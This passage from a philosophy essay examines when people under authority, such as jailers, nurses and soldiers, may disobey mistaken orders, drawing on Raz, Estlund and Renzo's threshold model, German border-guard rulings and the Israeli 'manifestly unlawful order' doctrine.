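One might reply that a month's work is not much to ask if a man's life depends on it. An engineer should check the sums for a bridge, even though nobody needs to check the bill for two coffees. Raz's point about saving effort has little force when the stakes are this high.

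His point about accuracy still matters. Imagine that 10 of 1,000 military orders are gravely wrong. A soldier who studies all of them carefully recognises 8 of the 10, but also condemns 99 of the 990 acceptable ones. If he disobeys every order he condemns, he is right 8 times out of 107. Disobeying might still be worth it if the 8 orders were for massacres and the other 99 only concerned the timing of convoys, but it would not be if some of the 99 were orders to defend a town.

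High stakes are therefore a better reason to recheck one's judgment than to trust it. A soldier told to fire on a house knows that lives are at stake before he has formed any view of whether the order is right. He can ask his commander to confirm the target, or point out that washing on the line suggests people live there, without deciding that his own judgment should override the order.

### How courts have drawn the line

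The German legal philosopher Gustav Radbruch needed a limit of this kind after the Second World War, when German courts had to decide how to treat Nazi law. His *Statutory Lawlessness and Supra-Statutory Law* (1946) describes a merchant named Göttig, who wrote on a lavatory wall that Hitler was a mass murderer and to blame for the war. A justice department clerk called Puttfarken informed on him, and a court had Göttig executed. After the war, another court sentenced Puttfarken to life imprisonment as an accomplice to murder, which implied that the judges who condemned Göttig were murderers. That would be hard to explain if the statutes they had applied were valid law.

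Under what is now called Radbruch's formula, enacted law normally takes precedence even when it is unjust, but a statute must give way when its conflict with justice becomes intolerable. Radbruch gave enacted law this precedence because people need to know what the law is, and he thought justice itself requires this certainty. He admitted that nobody could draw a sharp line where injustice becomes intolerable, but he thought a second line was much clearer. When lawmakers don't even attempt justice and deliberately betray equality, he held, what they produce isn't law at all.

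David Luban pointed out to Estlund that the idea of an intolerable conflict resembles Estlund's range of error. The idea of not even attempting justice is closer to the honest mistake standard. Luban added that Radbruch applied his formula to judges but exonerated executioners who carried out unjust death sentences. On that view, Elizabeth might be exonerated even when the judge who sent her the prisoner is not.

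German courts returned to the formula after reunification, when they tried East German border guards. The Bundesgerichtshof's *The shootings at the Berlin wall case* (1992) concerns two guards, aged 20 and 23, who saw a 20-year-old man climbing a ladder at the Berlin Wall in the early hours of 1 December 1984. One guard called to him and fired warning shots. Then both fired on automatic, 52 rounds in all, and one bullet killed him. They hadn't set out to kill him but accepted that they might. They had orders to stop every escape and had been taught the rule of thumb that a dead fugitive was better than a successful escape.

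The judges at the Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest ordinary court, accepted that East German officials would have regarded the shooting as lawful. They held that this legal justification was invalid because it put a ban on leaving the country above the life of an unarmed man who threatened nobody. They said that a justification could be rejected on such grounds only in extreme cases, and that the border killings could not be equated with Nazi mass murder. They also argued that judges could have read the East German border law consistently with the human rights treaty the country had joined. On that reading, the law had never permitted the killing, so the conviction didn't punish the guards under a rule made afterwards.

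The European Court of Human Rights later found no violation in the convictions of three East German leaders for deaths at the border. *Rejecting Radbruch* (2004) argues that the Court's judgment nonetheless clearly rejected Radbruch's formula, on which the German courts had relied. The leaders' guilt therefore didn't have to depend on his view of what counts as law.

An order's invalidity did not by itself make the guards guilty, because a soldier may be unable to see that an order is invalid. The Bundesgerichtshof explained that, under the German rule, soldiers have no duty to investigate their orders and may obey if they have doubts they can't resolve. They are guilty only if they recognise that the order is criminal or if this is obvious from what they know.

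The judges found this difficult to apply. The guards had grown up with intensive propaganda, no leading figure in East Germany had publicly criticised the shootings, and prosecutors had never charged a marksman. But most of the population disapproved of shooting at the border, and the authorities' secrecy suggested that they knew this. They had delayed treatment that would have saved the man, and told his father about the death three days later. The judges decided that even an indoctrinated person could see that it was wrong to kill an unarmed fugitive with automatic fire, and they upheld suspended sentences of under two years.

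German constitutional judges then came close to Raz's distinction between great and clear mistakes. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Unsuccessful constitutional complaints lodged by former members of the National Defence Council* (1996) explains that the severity of a human rights violation does not by itself prove that the violation was obvious to a soldier. A court must also consider his education, indoctrination and other circumstances. The judges still upheld a guard's conviction because they accepted that this killing was so dreadful that anyone would have seen it was wrong. When a border guard's case reached the European Court of Human Rights, a partly dissenting opinion on the legal database Lexploria was more sympathetic. The guard had volunteered for three years in the army, apparently at his father's insistence, and the opinion treats this as a sign of immaturity rather than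 loyalty to the border system.

Israeli law uses a more vivid test. In 1956, Israeli soldiers killed 49 residents of the Arab village of Kafr Qasim who were returning from their fields. According to Al-Monitor (2016), the army had declared a curfew half an hour earlier, which the villagers didn't know about. *Black Flag at a Crossroads* (2013) traces the doctrine of the "manifestly unlawful order" in Israeli military law to the trial that followed. Benjamin Halevy, the lead judge, wrote that the illegality of such an order should fly above it like a black flag. He excluded illegality that only a legal expert could detect, and required a breach "piercing the eye and revolting the heart".

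In Just Security's *The Legal Takeover of the Manifestly Unlawful Order Doctrine in Israel*, Or Bassok notes that "manifestly unlawful" can mean either clearly illegal or morally repulsive. If a colonel tells her driver to do 70 kilometres an hour in a 50 zone to reach a routine event on time, the order is clearly illegal but not morally repulsive. The order at Kafr Qasim was both illegal and repulsive. Halevy's wording requires both, so soldiers are neither released from orders with small, obvious faults nor blamed for grave faults they couldn't see.

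The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, has a similar rule in Article 33. A person who commits a war crime under orders has a defence only if he was legally obliged to obey the order, he didn't know it was unlawful, and it was not manifestly unlawful. The article treats every order to commit genocide or crimes against humanity as manifestly unlawful.

Under American military law, soldiers are to presume that an order is lawful. Estlund takes this presumption from the 1973 appeal of William Calley, a lieutenant who took part in killing villagers at My Lai in Vietnam and said that he had been following orders. The presumption didn't excuse him, because the court would not excuse obedience to an order that a person of ordinary sense would know to be unlawful.

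Estlund points out that this presumption differs from a range of error. The presumption helps a soldier who isn't sure whether an order is legal, but not one who is sure that it is slightly illegal. If regulations required three meals a day, a soldier who knew this would have no legal duty to obey an order to serve two, though Estlund thinks he might have a moral one. Criminal law can also excuse a soldier for obeying without implying that he had a duty to obey.

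Many national legal systems now make the defence of superior orders depend on whether the order was manifestly unlawful, according to Just Security. Armed forces increasingly ask lawyers to clear operations beforehand. A soldier who thinks an order is manifestly unlawful may therefore have to disagree with a lawyer as well as a commander.

### Judging the order and judging its limits

Estlund admits that "not even close" is vague, and a critic might say the standard leaves the decision to Jason again. The court can't be the only judge of whether it has gone too far, because a court that has gone badly wrong will usually think it hasn't. But if Jason is the judge, his own moral views will decide which orders bind him. A jailer who considers all prisons barbaric will think no prison sentence is close to just, and a pacifist will think no war is.

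The defender of authority can answer that Jason should ask whether the verdict is within bounds, meaning whether honest and competent jurors could have reached it, rather than weigh the evidence to reach his own conclusion about whether it is right. He can accept that they could have reached it and still think they were wrong. Similarly, when teachers check each other's marking, one who would have given an essay 58 will usually let a colleague's 63 stand but will query a 90.

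Courts rely on the same distinction when they review officials' decisions. *Reason and Authority in Administrative Law* (Grant, 2017) uses Raz's theory to separate an official's jurisdiction from the merits of the case. On this account, jurisdiction is the scope of the official's legitimate authority, and a decision within it pre-empts the reviewing court's own judgment. For example, a court may cancel a council's refusal to license a market stall because the council had no power over that street, but not just because the judges would have allowed the stall.

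Jason's task is harder than the judges'. They can often find the limits of the council's power in a statute, without considering whether the trader deserved a licence. Jason has to examine the merits, even if he doesn't have to settle them, because he can't tell whether a verdict is close to reasonable without looking at the evidence for it.

This is a real concession to the critic, but the court keeps most of its authority. Suppose Jason disagrees with 40 of the 1,000 verdicts he carries out. If he acted on his own view of each case, he would override all 40. If he instead overrode only those where no reasonable jury could have convicted, he might override 2. The court would still bind him in the other 38, even though he thinks it was wrong.

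The figures depend on Jason's ability to keep the two questions apart, which people find hard when they care about the answer. In May 2023, an Israeli airstrike killed three senior members of Islamic Jihad and ten civilians, three of them children. Just Security reports that Eli Bachar, a former chief legal adviser to Israel's security service, thought black flags marked the order because the commanders had known that about ten civilians would die. A few days before Bachar's article appeared, Ran Goren, a former deputy commander of the air force, had published one defending the pilots. He argued that pilots don't know everything that goes into choosing a target and can rely on the lawyers who check it. He thought a true black flag would strike a pilot's conscience without his having to search for one.

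Both men had held senior posts in Israeli security and accepted the black flag test, but they disagreed about what it required. The Ynetnews op-ed *The blatantly illegal order of the 'regulation bill'* applied the same test to a bill legalising settlement outposts, and urged the officials who would implement it to disobey. The bill's supporters plainly did not think it met the test. When people apply the test to a question that already divides their country, they can end up using "manifestly unlawful" to mean little more than that they strongly believe something is wrong.

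Leaving the question to lawyers would make the answers more uniform, but Bassok warns that it also lets everyone avoid responsibility. Each person can say they only supplied the intelligence, only approved the plan, or only fired the missile. Legal training also doesn't make anyone better at recognising that an order is repulsive. And if soldiers never judged orders themselves, the limit on obedience would protect nobody when both the lawyers and the commanders were wrong, as in East Germany, where guards were officially assured that they could shoot.

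So Jason has to keep some responsibility for judging whether an order is within bounds. He can make his judgment less partisan by asking a colleague who thinks the prisoner is guilty how the jurors could have reached their verdict despite the hospital records. If even she can't explain it, the problem is probably more than his disagreement with them. If she can, he learns that a reasonable person could reach the verdict, though he may still believe it is false. Her answer may also leave him undecided, and the range of error rule doesn't specify how sure he must be that an order is out of bounds before he disobeys it.

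## How sure an agent must be before disobeying

Many people would tell Jason to keep the cell locked if he thought it only slightly more likely than not that his prisoner was innocent, but not if he were almost certain of it. Renzo (2018) builds a theory of authority around this thought in *Political Authority and Unjust Wars*.

In one of Renzo's examples, a doctor orders a nurse to give a patient a pill. The doctor believes it will help, but it will kill the patient. Renzo thinks the order still gives the nurse a pro tanto duty to give the pill, because a hospital would work badly if nurses treated doctors' orders as mere advice. But if the nurse has very strong evidence that the pill is lethal, and is confident enough about it, he shouldn't give it. A theory of authority needs to explain both judgments.

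### Three models of what an order does

Under the additive model, which Yuan argued against, the nurse weighs the order against everything else he knows about the patient. The model explains why he may refuse to give a lethal pill, but it also encourages him to reconsider every prescription.

Raz's exclusionary model has the opposite problem, according to Renzo. The doctor was supposed to consider the danger to the patient, so the nurse may not act on it, however sure he is. Raz's possible exception for clear mistakes wouldn't always help, because the nurse might become sure only after an hour with the patient's records.

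On Renzo's presumptive model, a doctor's order gives the nurse a reason to follow it and a further reason to leave competing considerations out of his decision. The second reason holds by default, until the nurse is both justified in believing that the doctor has made a mistake and sufficiently confident that she has. He may then weigh the order against the danger to the patient. Renzo compares this to the presumption of innocence, which governs how a court treats a defendant until the prosecution proves its case, not what the court believes about him. Likewise, the nurse can think the doctor is probably wrong and still have a duty to follow the order.

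An example with invented numbers shows how the models differ. Suppose that holding the prisoner is a wrong of 100 points if he is innocent, that releasing him is a wrong of 40 points if he is guilty, and that the court's order adds 30 points in favour of holding him. If Jason is 60 percent sure the prisoner is innocent, the reasons against holding him come to 60 points (0.6 × 100), and the reasons for holding him come to 46 (0.4 × 40 + 30). At 95 percent, the totals are 95 and 32.

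| Model | Jason is 60% sure | Jason is 95% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | Disobey (60 against 46) | Disobey (95 against 32) |
| Exclusionary | Obey | Obey |
| Presumptive, with a 90% threshold | Obey | Disobey (95 against 32) |

Renzo doesn't assign weights to reasons, and he deliberately leaves the level of the threshold open. Multiplying each wrong by its probability is also an addition to his theory, since he thinks what ultimately counts is whether the man is innocent, not how likely that is. The exclusionary row assumes that Jason's doubts are about evidence the court was supposed to weigh. Renzo also warns against counting an order twice, once in the presumption and again after the presumption lapses. The table counts the order once, as the 30 points, but Jason would disobey at 95 percent even if the order counted for nothing after the presumption lapsed.

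The additive model could give the same answers as the presumptive one if the order weighed more. If *p* is Jason's confidence and *w* is the weight of the order, the reasons balance when

100*p* = 40(1 − *p*) + *w*, so *p* = (40 + *w*) ÷ 140

If the order has a weight of 30, Jason should disobey once he is more than 50 percent sure. With a weight of 86, he would have to be more than 90 percent sure. But suppose he is certain that a clerk has miscalculated a release date, and that holding the prisoner for the extra weeks is a wrong of 50 points. An order weighing 86 would still require him to hold the prisoner, even though he has no doubts. On the presumptive model, the order can weigh only 30 and still be strongly protected against his ordinary doubts, because the protection comes from the threshold rather than the weight.

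The models also differ about what remains of an order after stronger reasons have defeated it. Renzo imagines that a nurse can prevent a catastrophe only by giving a lethal pill to one of two patients. The nurse's own doctor ordered the pill for one patient, and a doctor from another hospital, who has no authority over him, ordered the pill for the other. On the additive model, his own doctor's order should decide which pill he gives. Renzo thinks the nurse should probably flip a coin, because the reasons to obey no longer count once they have been defeated, although he would owe his own doctor an explanation if he did not give the pill she ordered. This is hard to reconcile with Renzo's view that an outweighed duty keeps its original force.

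A critic of authority might ask why Jason's confidence should matter. If the man's innocence makes it wrong to hold him, holding him seems wrong whether Jason is 60 or 95 percent sure. Renzo answers that people lose the benefits of an authority if they challenge it whenever they disagree, but not if they challenge it in a limited number of cases. The example of the 100 choices supports him if confidence is a good guide to accuracy.

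An agent's confidence may also not match his evidence. A timid jailer might have a watertight alibi for his prisoner and still be only 70 percent sure the man is innocent, because he never trusts himself. It would be strange if his timidity gave him a duty to hold the man when a bolder colleague with the same evidence had no such duty. Renzo could avoid the problem by asking how confident the evidence *entitles* the jailer to be. Estlund reads the condition roughly this way.

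### The red light

Hurd's example of the red light on an empty road is an old problem for theories of authority. Many people find a duty to wait there so implausible that they doubt there are any duties to obey. Raz accepts that the drivers should stop. In his 2025 reply to critics, Renzo says that a driver who can see the road is clear easily meets the threshold, so she may weigh the order to stop against her reasons for driving on, but she doesn't have to. She would have to if stopping caused a serious injustice.

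Stopping still has to be the default, because drivers who stopped only when they saw a good reason to would sometimes miss one and cause accidents. Renzo's treatment of the case is more believable than Raz's, but it works only if the order itself has very little weight. The driver saves only a minute by going through the light, so if the order outweighed a minute of her time, she would still have to wait.

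### The duty to scrutinise

A jailer could avoid ever meeting the threshold for disobeying by refusing to read letters about his prisoners. Renzo rules this out by requiring people to scrutinise orders. For most orders, he accepts Schauer's suggestion that a quick look is enough and that people should follow a rule unless they notice something obviously wrong with it. He requires closer scrutiny when the authority may be biased or prone to error and a mistake could lead to serious injustice. An order to go to war meets both conditions, while the installation of an unnecessary traffic light meets neither.

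In 2018, Renzo said that the amount of scrutiny should be directly proportional to the likelihood of a mistake and the seriousness of the injustice. Taken literally, this means that if ten minutes' thought is enough for an order about prison meals, an order that is ten times as likely to be wrong and would do ten times as much harm calls for nearly 17 hours. In 2025, he said only that scrutiny is "a function of" the two factors. That is more sensible, because the right amount also depends on what scrutiny could achieve. Jason might learn a lot from 17 hours with the trial record, but a private who spends as long reading newspapers may learn nothing about the secret intelligence behind a war.

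Scrutiny can also lower an agent's confidence. Jason might be 92 percent sure the man is innocent after watching the trial on television, then read the transcript and find that the prosecutor had an answer to the alibi. If he ends up 70 percent sure, under Renzo's model he should hold the man.

Renzo's model allows the kind of deliberation that Quigley thought exclusionary reasons rule out. Jason may study the evidence to find out whether the court was wrong, but he may not weigh that evidence against the order until he meets the threshold. This is demanding in a different way, because a jailer who decides after a week of study that a man is probably innocent must still hold him, just as he would if he had never examined the evidence.

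### Good faith

Renzo's default applies only to legitimate authorities that act in good faith. To be legitimate, a state must be reasonably just, which for Renzo means that it adequately protects its members' basic human rights and doesn't deliberately violate other people's. A colonial regime that treated its own citizens well but committed atrocities abroad would have no authority even at home. Renzo doesn't require the state to be a democracy, unlike Estlund, who bases the duty to fight on democratic procedures.

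A legitimate state acts in good faith when it is trying to do what is just. Renzo treats this as equivalent to Estlund's idea of an honest mistake. If a state knows that a war is unjust, its order to fight creates no duty, not even one that other duties outweigh. An authority can also create duties only within its scope. The doctor can't give the nurse a duty to sing for her or to kill a patient, but she can give him a duty to administer a pill that she reasonably believes is good for the patient.

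Renzo argues that promises work in the same way. Suppose you promise a friend to turn on his garden irrigation while he is away. As you reach for the switch, you realise that flipping it will cause a short circuit and electrocute his neighbour. Renzo thinks you had a pro tanto duty to flip the switch, but that your duty not to harm the neighbour outweighs it. If you had known about the wiring when you made the promise, however, the promise would have created no duty, because nobody can deliberately give himself a duty to do something so wrong.

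Renzo acknowledges the philosopher Victor Tadros's worry that the good faith condition is hard to justify if authority rests on its good effects, as Renzo thinks it does. Two orders to fight might be equally harmful even if only one was sincere. Renzo could answer that a state that doesn't try to be just gives its citizens little reason to expect that obeying it will help them act justly. This answer would make good faith a useful sign of reliability, but it wouldn't explain why one insincere order from a generally reliable state should have no force at all.

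Renzo's threshold also doesn't settle how sure an agent must be about whether the condition is met. He says that people have a duty to find out whether their state is legitimate, but he states the threshold only for beliefs that the authority has made a *mistake*. Suppose Jason is 60 percent sure that the prosecutor bribed the jurors. If the jurors did take bribes, the order may have no force for him to weigh. But if a 60 percent suspicion of bad faith were enough to free him, jailers who couldn't meet the threshold for a mistake could easily disobey on that ground instead, since people who disagree with a verdict often suspect the motives behind it.

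### Being sure and being wrong

An agent can do everything Renzo asks, meet the threshold and still be wrong. Renzo discusses a soldier who has good evidence that a war is unjust when it is in fact just. Since the soldier has met the threshold, he should weigh his reasons for and against fighting. But in Renzo's view, he should weigh the facts, and the war's injustice is not one of them, so he has a duty to obey. If he refuses, he fails in that duty, though he may have an excuse, because blame depends on how people respond to their evidence.

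Applied to Jason, the theory gives these results:

| | The man is innocent | The man is guilty |
|---|---|---|
| Jason is below the threshold | Duty to hold him | Duty to hold him |
| Jason is above the threshold | Normally a duty not to hold him | Duty to hold him, but perhaps an excuse for not doing so |

Suppose each of twenty jailers is 95 percent sure that his own prisoner is innocent, and that jailers this sure are right 95 percent of the time. If they all disobey, about nineteen do what they ought to do and one fails in his duty. None of them can tell beforehand whether he will be the one who fails. The threshold therefore works well enough as advice about what a careful person should try to do, but meeting it doesn't guarantee that disobedience is right.

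In the table, a jailer who stays below the threshold and holds an innocent man has a full justification, but one who meets it and releases a guilty man has only an excuse, even if he was just as careful. Sánchez Brígido and Luciano Venezia object to the justification, arguing that a soldier who kills innocent people acts against what he has reason to do. Renzo replies that this assumes what they need to prove, because his theory is meant to explain how an order can give the soldier such a justification.

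Renzo compares the soldier to a judge who knows that a defendant is guilty but has to acquit him because the police obtained the crucial evidence improperly. The judge is justified because she followed the correct procedure and it led to an acquittal, regardless of how strong her evidence of his guilt is. Renzo says that a duty to obey or disobey likewise comes from following the correct procedure for deliberating.

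But this comparison raises a problem for Renzo's view of the soldier who wrongly disobeys. That soldier also followed the correct procedure, since he investigated the war, met the threshold and weighed the reasons as well as he could. If following the procedure justifies the soldier who wrongly obeys, Renzo needs to explain why it only excuses the soldier who wrongly disobeys. He could say that the obedient soldier has an actual order in his favour, while the disobedient one has only misleading evidence. But then the order, rather than the procedure, justifies the obedient soldier, and the comparison with the judge supports Renzo's view less.

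### Whether a mistaken order has any force

In 2025 the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy* published comments on Renzo's article by Thomas Christiano, Estlund and Christopher Kutz, along with Renzo's reply. Christiano (2025), in *War, Legitimacy, and Democracy*, agrees with much of the theory but asks why a mistaken order to fight should have any force at all. He tentatively suggests that a state might have authority to require its citizens to fight only in justified wars. A soldier ordered into an unjust war would then have no duty to obey, so there would be nothing to outweigh and no threshold to meet. He admits that disagreement is a problem for this view, because a state couldn't wage even just wars if too many citizens too often thought it was acting unjustly.

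Renzo replies that if only correct orders were binding, people would have to work out whether an order was correct before knowing whether it bound them. In his example, a factory manager who had to decide for herself which methods of disposing of industrial waste were safe would gain nothing from the authority's expertise. And when many people share a resource, an imperfect rule that everyone follows often protects it more than a better rule that only some follow.

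This reply shows that people need to be able to rely on orders without checking every one, but it doesn't show that mistaken orders are binding. A counterfeit banknote is worthless, yet shopkeepers accept most notes without testing them because most notes are genuine. Citizens of a decent state could similarly treat its orders as binding because most of them are. According to Christiano's suggestion, a soldier who did this and ended up in an unjust war would have an excuse but not a justification. Renzo says the same about soldiers who wrongly disobey.

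Venezia argues for a similar view of authority in general. If an authority is permitted to issue an order, it is acting within its jurisdiction and the order creates a duty; otherwise the order creates none. Venezia also finds it unclear how becoming more confident could give someone a new duty to disobey. Renzo answers that the soldier had a duty not to kill innocent people all along, and that meeting the threshold only allows him to take it into account. This answers the objection about confidence well, but it leaves open whether the mistaken order had any force.

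Venezia appeals to promises too, and Renzo replies that Venezia overlooks the difference between knowingly and unknowingly promising to do something terrible. But the irrigation example doesn't help Renzo as much as he thinks. Suppose you flip the switch without ever finding out about the wiring. Most people would say you had an excuse for killing Mrs. Clarke, not that you did what you ought to have done. Even if your promise had some force, it didn't outweigh her life just because you were unaware of the danger. Renzo needs mistaken orders to have more force than this, since he thinks a soldier who doesn't meet the threshold *ought* to fight in the unjust war.

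Christiano also worries that the threshold may be too easy to meet. He imagines a democracy deciding whether to attack a country that might attack it later. Some citizens think a probable attack would justify striking first, and others think only a nearly certain one would. After a long and lively debate, the first group wins the vote. People on the losing side may be confident and have good arguments, so under Renzo's theory they all seem free to disobey. Christiano thinks they may still owe it to their fellow citizens to go along with the decision.

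Renzo could answer that few of them would meet a high threshold. On the conciliatory view of disagreement, it is hard to justify being 90 percent sure of something when about half of the people who have thought carefully about it disagree. But on Kelly's original steadfast view, everyone who had reasoned correctly might stay as confident as before and refuse to fight. So how many people may disobey under the threshold depends on an unsettled dispute about how much disagreement should lower their confidence.

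### Severity and the default

Estlund objects that Renzo's threshold doesn't depend on how bad the order is. He imagines a soldier whose obedience would contribute to the imminent collapse of civilisation, while disobeying would carry little risk or other downside. If the threshold is 90 percent and the soldier is justifiably 85 percent sure of this, Renzo's theory seems to imply that he should obey. Estlund thinks nobody should accept that conclusion, so authority must have some exceptions based on severity alone. Critics of obedience can then ask why killing innocent people isn't one of them. Estlund considers this a fair question, though he doesn't think such killing is obviously an exception.

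Renzo replies that soldiers would defeat the purpose of having an authority if they assessed every order for severe injustice. He then considers a more limited exception, under which an order doesn't bind a soldier who has some reason to think that obeying could be disastrous, even if he is below the threshold. Renzo thinks this would prevent some disasters but cause others. A state might order its citizens to fight a war that is needed to save civilisation, and some soldiers might have misleading evidence that the war would destroy it. If that evidence were enough to release them, the state couldn't count on them when it needed them most. So Renzo concludes that obedience has to be the default.

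McMahan defends the opposite default, that a soldier who is uncertain about a war should presume that he ought not to fight, partly because killing innocent people is normally worse than failing to save them. Suppose that McMahan's soldier fights only if he is at least 90 percent sure that the war is just, and Renzo's refuses only if he is at least 90 percent sure that it is unjust. They will act differently whenever both are between 10 and 90 percent sure that the war is just, which probably covers most soldiers in most wars. Estlund thinks the appeal to caution addresses a different question, namely what people should do when they don't know what they ought to do. But a theory that makes obedience depend on confidence needs an answer to that question too.

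Renzo is right that wrongful disobedience can be as disastrous as wrongful obedience. But his example doesn't answer Estlund's, in which wrongful disobedience would do very little harm. If a soldier might prevent the end of civilisation by refusing to press a button, and nothing much will happen if he is wrong, the fact that refusing would be disastrous in some other war is no reason to press it.

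### A threshold that varies with the stakes

One could answer Estlund by lowering the threshold as the stakes rise. The additive model only partly supports this idea. The table below uses the earlier weight of 30 for an order and invented figures for the two possible errors. Its last column gives the confidence at which the reasons for and against obeying balance.

| Order | Wrong of obeying if the order is mistaken | Wrong of disobeying if the order is correct | Balance point |
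|---|---|---|---|
| Hold Jason's prisoner | 100 | 40 | 50% |
| Press a button that may end civilisation, when refusing costs little | 10,000 | 10 | 0.4% |
| Fight a war that will either end civilisation or save it | 10,000 | 10,000 | 50% |

The balance point falls almost to zero when only obedience is dangerous, but it stays near 50 percent when both errors would be catastrophic. So the threshold should fall as wrongly obeying becomes worse compared with wrongly disobeying, not simply as the stakes rise. This threshold would meet Estlund's objection without letting a slight doubt release soldiers from a necessary war.

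Renzo might still find 50 percent too low for the war. A good reason to set the threshold higher is that people are often less reliable than they feel. If soldiers who feel 90 percent sure that a war is unjust are right only half the time, then requiring them to feel 90 percent sure before they disobey sets the actual threshold at about 50 percent. For the same reason, Jason should be wary of acting when he feels 60 percent sure.

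A more serious problem is that Jason would have to weigh the reasons for and against the order before he could calculate his threshold. The presumptive model was supposed to stop him from weighing those reasons until he had met the threshold. People who hate an order also tend to exaggerate the harm it will do, so the threshold would fall furthest for the people whose judgment is least reliable.

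Fixing the required levels of certainty in advance, for broad kinds of order, would be safer. A soldier might need to be nearly certain before disobeying an order about rations and fairly sure before refusing to fight in a war, but he could refuse on any serious doubt if the order would cause an irreversible catastrophe and waiting would do little harm. He can usually tell whether an order requires killing, and whether there is time to wait, without first deciding whether the killing is justified. Renzo's model could accommodate these levels, since he leaves the threshold open and already requires more scrutiny when more is at stake.

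Someone would have to set the levels of certainty required for disobedience, and the authority has an interest in setting them high. A government that expected opposition to its war could declare that only certainty excuses disobedience. A soldier therefore can't let the authority alone decide how sure he must be. He also has reason to distrust a threshold he sets himself after hearing an order he dislikes, because he then has an interest in setting it low.

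## Orders that wrong people outside the authority's rule

Jason's prisoner, even if innocent, may have some duty to accept the verdict of a court he lives under, but a villager has no such duty to a foreign army that shells her house.

Renzo thinks this difference makes it harder to defend an order to fight than an order to hold a prisoner. The problem also arises outside war. In his other example, a state orders its citizens to dispose of toxic waste in a way that harms people in a neighbouring country.

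### The argument from foreign victims

Someone who doubts that Estlund's conclusion about jailers extends to soldiers can argue as follows:

1. Jason may hold an innocent man partly because the man is under the court's authority too, and so has a duty to accept its honest mistakes.
2. A state has no authority over people in other countries, so they have no duty to accept its honest mistakes.
3. People keep their right not to be killed if they have done nothing to lose it and have no duty to bear the costs of the mistake.
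4. So the victims of an unjust war keep this right, however carefully the attacking state made its decision.
5. So even if Jason may hold his prisoner, it doesn't follow that a soldier may kill them.

Revisionists about war add that no duty to obey is strong enough to justify killing someone who still has this right. They conclude that soldiers must refuse to fight in unjust wars.

The victims include soldiers defending their country. Parry and Viehoff, in *Instrumental Authority and Its Challenges*, illustrate the revisionist view with a police officer who uses lethal force to stop an armed robbery. Although he threatens the robbers' lives, he keeps his right not to be shot by them. Similarly, a soldier doesn't become a legitimate target just by resisting an unjust invasion.

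The first premise is open to doubt. Suppose a navy picks up a foreign sailor at sea, and a court convicts him of piracy after a fair trial. He is innocent, and he has never visited the court's country or lived under its laws. If Jason has as strong a duty to hold the sailor as to hold a local burglar, the sailor's own duty to the court can't be what justifies holding him.

But the sailor had a trial, where the court listened to his side and made the prosecution prove its case. A parliament debating a war rarely hears from the people it might attack, and they can't vote it out afterwards. So the important difference between the sailor and the villager may be that someone had to listen to him. Her complaint is stronger than his whether or not that is the reason.

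Estlund could accept this and still defend the soldier's duty. On his theory of normative consent, an authority binds people who would be wrong to refuse it, and the villager would do no wrong by refusing to let a foreign parliament decide whether to shell her house. But he only needs to show that the order binds the soldier. The villager could then be free to shoot at the soldier even though he has a duty to attack her. This result is uncomfortable but not contradictory, and philosophers of war disagree about whether to accept it.

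### Traditional and revisionist views of soldiers

*Soldiers and Moral Tragedy* (Kutz 2025) describes a soldier named Jose, who volunteered for the army of a reasonably just state. The state sent him to fight abroad in a war its leaders called lawful and right. Jose knew people disagreed about the war, but he believed his government. He followed the rules of war. He killed enemy soldiers, and he killed or displaced a larger number of civilians. Years later, most jurists conclude that the war was illegal and plainly unjust, and Jose agrees.

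In Kutz's story, the government may have invented some of its claims. If the leaders lied, neither Renzo nor Estlund would say that Jose had a duty to fight, because both require the leaders' mistake to be honest. To test their theories, suppose that the leaders believed what they said.

On the traditional view, which Walzer defends, Jose was permitted to fight and had a duty to do so. He is responsible for his own conduct on the battlefield, and his leaders are responsible for the war. If the enemy captures him, they should hold him as a prisoner of war and release him when the fighting ends.

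Kutz gives several arguments for this division of responsibility. Soldiers who expected punishment merely for fighting would have less reason to fight within the rules. Small countries also depend on allies whose soldiers will turn up when ordered, and would be easier to attack if each of those soldiers first made up his own mind about the war. Walzer himself appeals more to the value of loyalty to a political community.

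The arguments about incentives support a policy of not punishing soldiers like Jose, but they don't show that he did nothing wrong to the people he killed. Similarly, a good reason to punish jailers for opening gates doesn't show that every jailer who opens one acts wrongly. The argument from loyalty might explain why Jose owed something to his own country, but the villager doesn't share that loyalty.

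Revisionists, who include McMahan, Cécile Fabre, Helen Frowe and Victor Tadros, deny that acting for a state changes what people may do to one another. On their view, if Jose wasn't permitted to kill these people as a private person, he couldn't acquire a duty to kill them by joining an army. Most revisionists still don't want to punish soldiers for fighting in unjust wars. Parry and Viehoff explain that many of them think soldiers would ignore a law against it, and that such a law would give an army already breaking it no incentive to spare civilians. Kutz thinks it is coherent but somewhat half-hearted to hold soldiers responsible without wanting to do anything about it.

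A revisionist could also accept that soldiers should occasionally keep fighting in an unjust war. Renzo imagines a country whose defeat would destabilise a region and cause far more innocent deaths than its victory. Its soldiers should keep fighting to prevent those deaths, not because they were ordered to, and they would have the same reason without the order.

Renzo's own view lies between the two, since his presumptive model requires Jose to obey unless he becomes justifiably confident that the war is unjust. Kutz doubts that this middle position is stable. In a country where people argue openly about its wars, the government has an answer to every criticism, so few soldiers would become confident enough to refuse. Renzo's view would then have almost the same practical results as Walzer's.

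Courts may not help a soldier who wants the question settled. Kutz mentions a US Army captain who sued in 2016 over his orders to fight ISIS, arguing that Congress hadn't authorised that war. A judge dismissed the case, partly on the ground that political institutions should answer such questions.

Kutz thinks Renzo's model works better for orders about *how* to fight, because the rules are clearer and soldiers learn them in training. Jose should refuse to shell a building he knows is a working hospital. But he should obey if his commanders say the hospital also holds weapons, their lawyers have approved the attack, and he sees nothing to contradict the intelligence. He would regret the patients' deaths, but Kutz doesn't expect him to feel the guilt he might feel about having joined an unjust war.

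### Nukraine and the Restrictive View

If the villager keeps her right not to be killed, a defender of obedience has to explain how an order could matter enough to justify killing her. On the Restrictive View, no order could. Estlund argues that this view has implausible implications too, so its supporters can't win just by pointing out that his own view is hard to believe. He doesn't claim to have refuted the Restrictive View.

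In his example, Crushia invades Nukraine with a million or more soldiers, and there are 450,000 victims (about 350,000 soldiers and 100,000 civilians), or at most 0.45 victims per invader. He rounds these figures in the direction that weakens his argument.

The Restrictive View allows several grounds for killing an invader. Estlund designed the example so that none of them applies to most of the Crushian soldiers, most of the time:

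| Possible ground for killing a Crushian soldier | Why it usually fails |
|---|---|
| He is responsible for fighting on the unjust side | Crushia gave most of its soldiers no reasonable choice |
| He is about to kill or severely injure someone | This is true for only a tiny part of his time in combat |
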